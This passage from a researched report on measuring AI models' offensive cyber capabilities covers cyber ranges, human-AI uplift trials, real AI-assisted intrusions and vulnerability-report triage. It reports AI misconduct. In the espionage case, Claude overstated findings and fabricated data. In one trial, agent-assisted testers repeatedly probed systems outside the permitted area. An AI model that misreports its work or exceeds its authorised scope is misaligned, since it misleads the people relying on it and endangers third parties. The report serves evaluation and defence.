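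Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. An attacker has to get through ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck among the office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so.

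In both ranges, the model starts with access to a small, undefended company network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

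AISI spent about five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the range's designers used threat modelling, working out who might attack and how before choosing the defences, and that the range went through a security design review. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

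The company's network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work. Computers run protective software and sign or encrypt the messages they send one another. The model starts on a computer with network access but no login details for the company. It must gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part and prove this by retrieving a secret that belongs to the main administrator's account. AISI told the models only the objective.

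Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route. This makes it more like a real company's network, but it also means the builders could not be certain a way in existed.

As it turned out, two of the three models AISI tested solved the range:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
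| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, but Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 warns against comparing those five hours with the five months people spent on the range. They were building and securing a network, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to break into it.

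AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The earlier ranges had planted weaknesses, which may have given models less need for original research, so part of the change could be due to the different range.

Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as AISI notes, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Zorz adds that a person steering the model could improve results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

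### What the setup error changed

AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The expert reviewers had looked at the network's design, which could be sound even if some devices had the wrong settings.

When a range has no planted route, it can be difficult to decide what counts as an error, because every successful attack depends on something the builders overlooked. Finding a mistake that a real company might also make is part of the test. AISI treats this mistake as a flaw in the test because it was in the range's own equipment and changed where the models started.

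Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the runs as having started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. This is a common way to test a company's internal defences. The models still had no login details and had to take control of the research computers. Sol failed on the same range, which suggests that the foothold alone was not enough.

AISI concludes that the two Astra models can compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes nobody placed for them. Because the models had a head start, the runs don't show how often they would have succeeded from outside the network. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

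AISI also concludes that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, its highest category of cyber risk. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, because the models were given only a goal and AISI judged their methods to be original. However, it is weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack end-to-end, because the setup error let them skip the beginning.

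It is also debatable how well protected the target was. Zorz reports that AISI turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and that the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. By contrast, Irregular, which tested individual products, reported that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Besides this difference in what was tested, the evaluators do not mean exactly the same thing by "hardened".

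AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than they showed. This is reasonable for their abilities on this range. But the 12 successes out of 12 don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the models had a head start, their safeguards were off and nobody was trying to stop them.

### Irregular's simulated campaigns

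CyScenarioBench uses a collection of scenarios, so its results depend less on the peculiarities of a single network. Irregular divides its challenges into three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests several steps along one branch of an attack tree, and a campaign simulates a full attack with several possible routes. This helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks a skill or cannot combine the skills it has. They also record what went wrong in a run, such as the model choosing the wrong branch or planning a step that was impossible in the network's current state.

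The scenarios include things that AISI's ranges leave out. Simulated employees have different jobs and levels of security awareness, and the model may try to deceive them. Some scenarios contain recordings of simulated meetings. Monitoring tools respond to the model's actions in ways meant to be plausible. Each addition requires the designers to make further judgements. If they make the employees too trusting, for instance, a model will look better at deception than it is.

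GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on these scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%. The models were much closer on Irregular's separate tasks:

| Type of separate task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol and Astra scored nearly the same on network attacks, but Sol scored less than half as much as Astra on the scenarios. High scores on separate tasks are also not enough to show that a model can carry out a whole attack, since Astra had perfect scores in two categories and still fell well short of one on the scenarios. Astra may have had trouble joining the steps together, but the scenarios may also have contained harder steps or required evasion, at which it succeeded only about half the time.

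Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. The firm acknowledges that the environments are still artificial, that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse, and that the benchmark does not fully cover several AI agents working together. It has since proposed SOLVE+, which extends its system for scoring the difficulty of single tasks to whole scenarios.

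### How the ranges differ from a defended company

The table compares the tests with a company that has a competent security team. AISI's two early ranges share a column because they are alike in these respects.

| Feature | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy | CyScenarioBench | Defended company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Partly inside, because of the setup error | Not public | Usually outside, sometimes with a stolen password |
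| Way in | Planted | Not planted | Weaknesses for the model to discover | Unknown, and changes over time |
| Defensive software | None | Automatic protection, with some Windows features off | Simulated monitoring tools | Several tools, many of them in the cloud |
| Response to an alarm | None | Automatic controls only | Simulated response | Staff investigate and intervene |
| Cost to the attacker of raising an alarm | None | An action may fail, but nobody follows it up | Depends on the simulated response | May lose all access |
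| Employees | None | None | Simulated | Real people, who may be deceived or may notice something odd |

Some differences make Zero Energy harder to attack than a real network. It is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies, so there are fewer possible ways in. The models also had no internet access. But a larger network takes longer to explore and gives an attacker more chances to make a mistake.

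The lack of people responding to alarms is probably more important. The Astra models had no need to avoid detection on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether they could have. In Irregular's tests on separate tasks, evasion was the only category in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol, so a model that is much better at breaking in may be no better at staying hidden.

Defenders also have to act in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours, so an attack that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning. A team that watches its network around the clock might stop it, but a company that doesn't read its alerts until Monday would be too late. Anyone designing a range with active defenders would therefore have to specify the defenders' response time as well as their skill.

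RAND recommends that evaluators use environments with active defenders, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Human defenders would make these tests more realistic, but they would get tired, learn from earlier runs and make different decisions each time. AI defenders would be easier to reset and run many times, but the result would depend on two models, so a successful attack could mean that the attacker was strong or that the defender was weak.

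## Comparing models with people, and people with and without models

It is hard to say how impressive the Astra models' success on Zero Energy is without knowing how people would have done. Evaluators include people in their tests to answer such questions. Of the three designs they use, only the controlled trial directly measures what a model adds to a human attacker.

| Design | What evaluators compare | What it can show about a real attacker |
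|---|---|---|
| Model against professionals | The results of both on the same target | Whether a model could replace skilled people the attacker would otherwise need, and at what price |
| Difficulty in human time | The model's success rate with the time experts need for each task | How large a job the attacker could hand over to the model |
| Controlled trial | People who have the model with similar people who don't | How much better the attacker would do with the model, if the attacker resembles the participants |

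### Ten professionals on a live network

In a penetration test, an organisation lets security specialists attack its systems and report what they find. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a large university's computer science network while people were using it. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, five of them reachable only through the university's private connection. Their paper, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

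The researchers recruited participants through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and chose ten professionals based on questionnaires about their experience, certificates and published vulnerabilities. Each received $2,000 and a student-level account on the network. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work, spread over up to four days, and recorded the participants' screens.

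They also tested six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a harness they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, up to eight of which ran at once during the study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, rotated several companies' models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

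Because the agents could have damaged a working network, a researcher watched every session live and could stop it. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network. No agent left the permitted area.

The research group triaged the submissions with the IT staff. Each valid finding earned from 1 point (informational) to 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical complexity. The complexity points depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each rated on a ten-point scale. Exploiting the flaw earned *D* + *E*, and only confirming that it existed earned *D* − 0.2*E*. A flaw with *D* = 4 and *E* = 6 was worth 10 complexity points if exploited and 2.8 if only confirmed. Lin and colleagues chose to reward difficult work, although ordinary penetration tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit.

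The table shows seven of the 15 ranked entries.

| Place | Participant | Submissions | Confirmed share | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
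| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and beat nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends on the scoring, though. If only severity had counted, the professional in fourth place would have won, ARTEMIS would still have come second, and the overall winner would have come fourth. The overall winner had also studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

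The study's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and only six of its 11 submissions were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, and exclude the cost of the researcher who watched each session and the people who triaged the findings. The $60 figure is also low for this kind of work, since it is based on an average American salary, and the study itself paid $2,000 for about ten hours, or about $200 an hour.

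ARTEMIS had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical remote console. ARTEMIS reported some minor faults in the same console and moved on. It also reported logging in to systems that had sent it back to the login page, a mistake a person would have seen immediately. But working from the command line helped at least once, when both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that modern browsers refused to load, while the professionals who tried that server gave up.

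Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could find vulnerabilities it had missed. They chose four that people had found and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each one at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it, so at least some of its failures were on vulnerabilities it was capable of finding.

The harness made a large difference on the real network. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and none when it ran in CyAgent, an older harness. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, the same model solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. An evaluator who had compared the harnesses only on those tasks would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered. Two of the other agents refused the assignment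 and a third got stuck during reconnaissance, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of what the underlying models can do.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, which made the conditions easier than in a real attack. However, the test was shorter than the one or two weeks that professionals usually have, which made it harder. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the second-place result reflects what agents could do in 2025 and probably understates what they can do now.

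### Measuring difficulty in human time

Few evaluators can afford to hire ten professionals for every new model. A cheaper method is to time people on a fixed set of tasks and reuse those times for each model. This gives each model a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability.

Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks that take an expert ten minutes, 80% of those that take half an hour and 40% of those that take four hours. Its 80% time horizon is half an hour, measured in the expert's time, though the model may take two minutes or two days. Its 50% horizon would be between half an hour and four hours, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

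AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks it uses for this purpose and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold.

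When AISI left out any one model, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. For software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

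Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it could not find out from its tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token limit.

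If a model solves every task, evaluators can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 80%. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the comparison with older models fair, but it makes the estimates for the newest models depend heavily on a limit that AISI considers low. Longer tasks would help, but someone would have to pay experts to spend days on each one, and even the six longest tasks have few measured times.

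A time horizon also doesn't measure how much a model helps people with different levels of skill. A novice may need weeks for a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, or may be unable to do it at all. A model that can do the task saves the expert only 16 minutes, but it may let the novice do something they couldn't do before.

### Trials with and without the model

Evaluators measure uplift directly with randomized controlled trials, like those used in medicine. They recruit people of known skill, give a random half the model, set everyone the same tasks and time limit, and compare the results. They assign the model at random because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled, or more desperate, than those who don't.

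Few published trials compare how well people carry out cyberattacks with and without a model. Meta ran an early one in 2024 for CyberSecEval 3, its set of security tests. Sixty-two volunteers, all Meta employees, attempted hacking challenges first without the company's Llama 3 model and then with it. Meta found no statistically significant improvement. Since everyone used the model second, practice could have affected the results.

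AISI later commissioned a larger trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Between September 2025 and January 2026, all participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack.

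Most of the differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with access to AI, and the share of technical participants was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so the results on those chains don't show whether AI helped people complete an attack. The model helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suspect that it gave them the basic knowledge, or the motivation, to keep going. The model refused requests from half of the people with access, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. The uplift might have been larger with safeguards off.

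Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures are also not significant, and they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the gain.

A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance in a small trial. The trial's 157 participants, divided by skill and by access to AI, make four groups of about 39 on average. If a trial had 40 novices in each group, and 48% finished with the model and 30% without it, the difference would be 18 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 110 people per group, and detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400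 per group. Yet a rise of 5 points could matter if thousands of novices were trying to break into companies.

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its results also no longer described the tools a novice could get. In a follow-up that refers to April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung. Trial participants using chatbots had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

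### A trial with an agent

In a second trial, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for an eight-hour penetration test of a simulated network. They paired them mainly by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use an AI agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran the agent once without human help.

Experts checked every candidate finding against the recorded evidence, and two of them independently rated the severity of each distinct finding they accepted. They agreed on 115 of 128, and a third expert helped to settle the rest. The scores used the same severity points as the university study but left out its points for complexity.

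| Outcome | People with the agent | People without it | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found a flaw in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had more findings and a higher score. Yu and colleagues could detect this effect with only 40 people because it was large and consistent. Aguirre's team studied different people, tasks and models, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from replacing a chatbot with an agent. Still, the newer trial is better evidence about an attacker who already has some experience and uses current tools.

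Thirteen of the people with an agent got further into the network than the agent did alone, even though the agent alone scored higher than the average person using it. The agent's 22 findings were all on the outer part of the network. For an attacker who wants the library's membership records, reaching the internal network is more useful than finding many flaws on the public website. The agent ran alone only once, which isn't enough to show that it could never get in without a person.

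Yu and colleagues' transcripts show what some participants contributed. When the agent reported that it had run out of ideas, one participant insisted on a broader search, and the agent eventually broke into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. The agent may also have narrowed people's choices, since 12 of the 13 who got in with its help used the same entry point. Two people without the agent got in through a gateway that nobody in the other group managed to exploit. The highest individual score, 158, also came from someone without the agent.

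The agent also created more work for the experts, who had to review 411 candidate findings from its users and 139 from the others. They rejected about 26% of the findings from people with the agent and about 19% from people without it. Some rejected findings were real but repeated an earlier result.

The results come from one model, one network and a single working day. Participants with the agent also made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted area, compared with eight by participants without it. This is a serious fault in a professional, but it would matter to a criminal only because careless probing is easier to notice, and the trial did not measure detection.

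Hacking contests attract many more people, but teams usually choose their own tools. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams with agents were considerably more productive, while less skilled ones did worse. Aguirre and colleagues found hints of the opposite, with novices gaining most. Both could be true, because a chatbot may help a beginner get started while an agent needs a user who can tell when it is wrong. The strongest teams may also simply have been the ones best able to set up an agent, a possibility that a randomised trial would have ruled out.

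Better trials would need more participants, tasks of intermediate difficulty and current models. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and suggested shared task libraries and infrastructure that records which version of everything a trial used. Both would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears.

### Evidence from real attacks

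Real attackers face live defenders and choose their own targets, so their attacks are the most realistic evidence available. These attacks are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because there is no control group and outsiders learn only about the attacks that somebody noticed.

The best-documented case is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The attackers built a system in which copies of Claude carried out separate parts of an operation, mostly with freely available security tools. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example,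 Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of the requests and the pattern of activity. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that this figure has met with scepticism. Even if it is accurate, it measures how the group divided its labour, not uplift. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and less AI, but Anthropic can't know because it saw only what the group did with Claude.

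The attackers also had to check Claude's work. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude's output included passwords that did not work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It may be a smaller obstacle for an attacker than for an evaluator, since an attacker can often test a claim directly, for example by trying a password. Anthropic does not report what share of Claude's claims were false, or how much time the attackers lost to them.

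One campaign by a skilled group is weak evidence of how ordinary criminals use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 69% developing attack tools or other capabilities. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. They also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

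Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), and concluded that the attackers who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide. The score combines the attacker's intentions, the model's ability to help and the possible damage, so it doesn't compare what anyone achieved with and without Claude. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their messages and use of tools. The researchers also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample wasn't random.

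Wider counts depend on what people publish. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which somebody had stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. Of these, 80 were from 2025 and 177 from the unfinished year 2026. The database rated the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases. AI assisted a human attacker in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in only 25. The database's editors warn that they are counting reports, which can increase because journalists and security firms have started to look for AI.

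Two cases from late 2026 show how fast and cheap AI-assisted attacks can be. An intruder at an internet provider used an AI tool to compromise three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes a hacker who allegedly breached the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000, or less than $50 each. Neither case shows how long the attack would have taken, or what it would have cost, without AI.

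Success rates from such cases are even less reliable. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland succeeded. Failed attacks are less likely to be investigated closely enough to reveal that an agent was behind them, so this 80% rate can't be generalized to all such attacks.

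In November 2026 Google announced what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such AI tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. If that is typical, investigators may find these attacks more easily than stealthier ones by skilled people, and published cases will overstate the share of attacks that AI carries out.

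## Separating real vulnerabilities from false positives

Yu and colleagues' trial produced only 550 candidate findings, so experts could check every one. A model that searches a thousand real programs can report tens of thousands, with no hidden flag to show which are real. People have to triage them, and the success rate they publish depends heavily on what they count as a success.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a well-documented case. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. It also uses its models to search open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to the maintainers, who look after the projects and decide what to change. Many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for the open-source work, up to 2 November, on a dashboard.

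### From a report to a repair

Suppose a model has searched the code of the library's website and filed a dozen reports. A reviewer might work through them like this:

1. Remove duplicates. Four reports may describe the same missing check as it appears on four pages. If one repair fixes all of them, they are one vulnerability.
2. Reproduce the problem by following the report's instructions on a clean copy of the website. If nothing forbidden happens, the report may be wrong, or its instructions may be incomplete.
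3. Judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw and whether the project means to prevent what it allows. This second part depends on the project's threat model, its assumptions about who might attack and what needs protection. Librarians are supposed to see every reservation, so a report that they can do so will reproduce perfectly and still describe no vulnerability.
4. Rate the severity, which depends on what an attacker needs beforehand and what they gain.
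5. Check whether a fix already exists and, if not, write a report for the maintainers.
6. Wait for the maintainers, who may accept the report, lower its severity, treat it as an ordinary bug or decide not to fix it.

The first step is necessary because models find the same flaws repeatedly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic assigns each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies don't report the same bug.

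An outside reviewer can do most of the early steps but often has to guess at the third. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists questions that a project's maintainers can answer, such as whether anyone can reach the affected component, whether someone has already found the flaw, and whether it lies outside the project's security boundary.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities, exploits and fixes

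In early November 2026, Anthropic sent 45 vulnerability reports in one email to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. The maintainers had signed up for a free service that Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes as a fast track for projects willing to receive reports that no human has reviewed. One vulnerability was rated medium severity and the other 44 low.

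In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers accepted five reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described real bugs that had no effect on security, or too little to count as vulnerabilities. Three described things that weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

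Of the same 45 reports, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The 11% figure is also lower because curl had recently begun to dismiss more of the unlikely problems it would once have rated low severity. Even so, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year.

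When Stenberg wrote about the reports two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for attention, so the maintainers had dealt with about 30, six times as many as they had accepted as vulnerabilities. A count of fixes can also be far lower than the number of vulnerabilities if maintainers are busy or decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing.

A real bug is not necessarily exploitable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it produced on a five-level scale. It produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top level, which means complete control over what the program does next. All of these crashes were evidence of a bug, but fewer than 2% came with proof that an attacker could take over the program. More of them might be exploitable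 with further effort, so ten is a minimum.

### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

The dashboard has separate counts for several of these standards.

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
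| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings sent to maintainers after a firm's check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers have responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers have released a fix |

Six firms do the reviewing and write the reports for the maintainers. The "true positive rate" that Anthropic publishes, 94.2%, is the confirmed share.

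Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate counts duplicates as true positives, along with findings that the maintainers won't fix. The duplicates include real bugs that someone else had already reported. Maintainers may refuse to fix a bug because it is outside their threat model or in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic includes these cases because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns the maintainers' views only after they receive a report.

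This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model is making things up, but not how many new vulnerabilities it has found. Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs could have counted as true positives if one of the firms had reviewed them. Anthropic itself calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

The table covers two separate routes by which reports reach maintainers, so not every number is a subset of the one before it. Maintainers have received 5,087 reports, 63% of them directly, without a firm's check. The 94.2% figure doesn't apply to these direct reports, which may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. On the other route, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were presumably duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says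 that many others are waiting because of limited capacity.

Many direct reports went to maintainers who had asked to see everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk. The November figure is lower because Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and stopped counting them. Its public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report now marks 1,654 entries as duplicates. If most of these were direct reports, as the drop suggests, about a third of the reports that skipped the outside check repeated another one. Removing duplicates is the first step of triage, and maintainers probably had to do some of this work for these reports.

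### What the unreviewed findings could contain

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real vulnerabilities. The 94.2% would apply to them only if the firms had reviewed a random sample.

The findings that outside firms reviewed were far from a random sample, at least in the project's early months. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had rated 27% of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity by May. Of the roughly 1,900 findings reviewed by then, more than 90% had one of those ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, warned that the confirmed share at the time, 90.8%, may describe only the best candidates.

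A model's reliability might differ between serious and minor flaws. In May the firms confirmed 90.6% of the findings the model had rated high or critical, almost the same rate as for the whole reviewed group. This is mildly reassuring, but the group included only about 150 findings with lower ratings, and nobody had picked those at random either.

Without an assumption about the unreviewed findings, the data allow a very wide range. Let *q* be the share of them that are real. The share of all candidates that are real is then

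(6,009 + 31,590 × *q*) / 37,966

The result is 15.8% if none of the unreviewed findings are real (*q* = 0), 57.4% if half are, and 99.0% if all are (*q* = 1). It can't reach 100% because the firms have already rejected 367 findings. The range is 83 percentage points wide because 83% of the candidates are unreviewed, and checking more of the most promising ones would narrow it only slowly.

Even if all 629 patched findings were vulnerabilities that the firms had never reviewed, the minimum would rise only to 17.5%.

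A small random audit would do much better. Suppose reviewers checked 400 of the unreviewed findings, chosen at random, and confirmed 280 of them, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unreviewed findings that are real would run from about 65.5% to 74.5%. Combined with the findings already reviewed, that would put the share of all candidates that are real between about 70% and 78%. The audit would take about a sixteenth as many reviews as the firms have already done.

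The reviewers would have to finish checking every finding they drew, even those that were tedious to reproduce, or the sample would no longer be random. They could also record separately whether each finding was a real bug, whether it was a vulnerability under the project's own threat model, and whether it was new. The audit would then show whether the share of valid candidates is closer to the 94.2% that the firms confirmed or the 11% that curl accepted.

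### Who decides how serious a flaw is?

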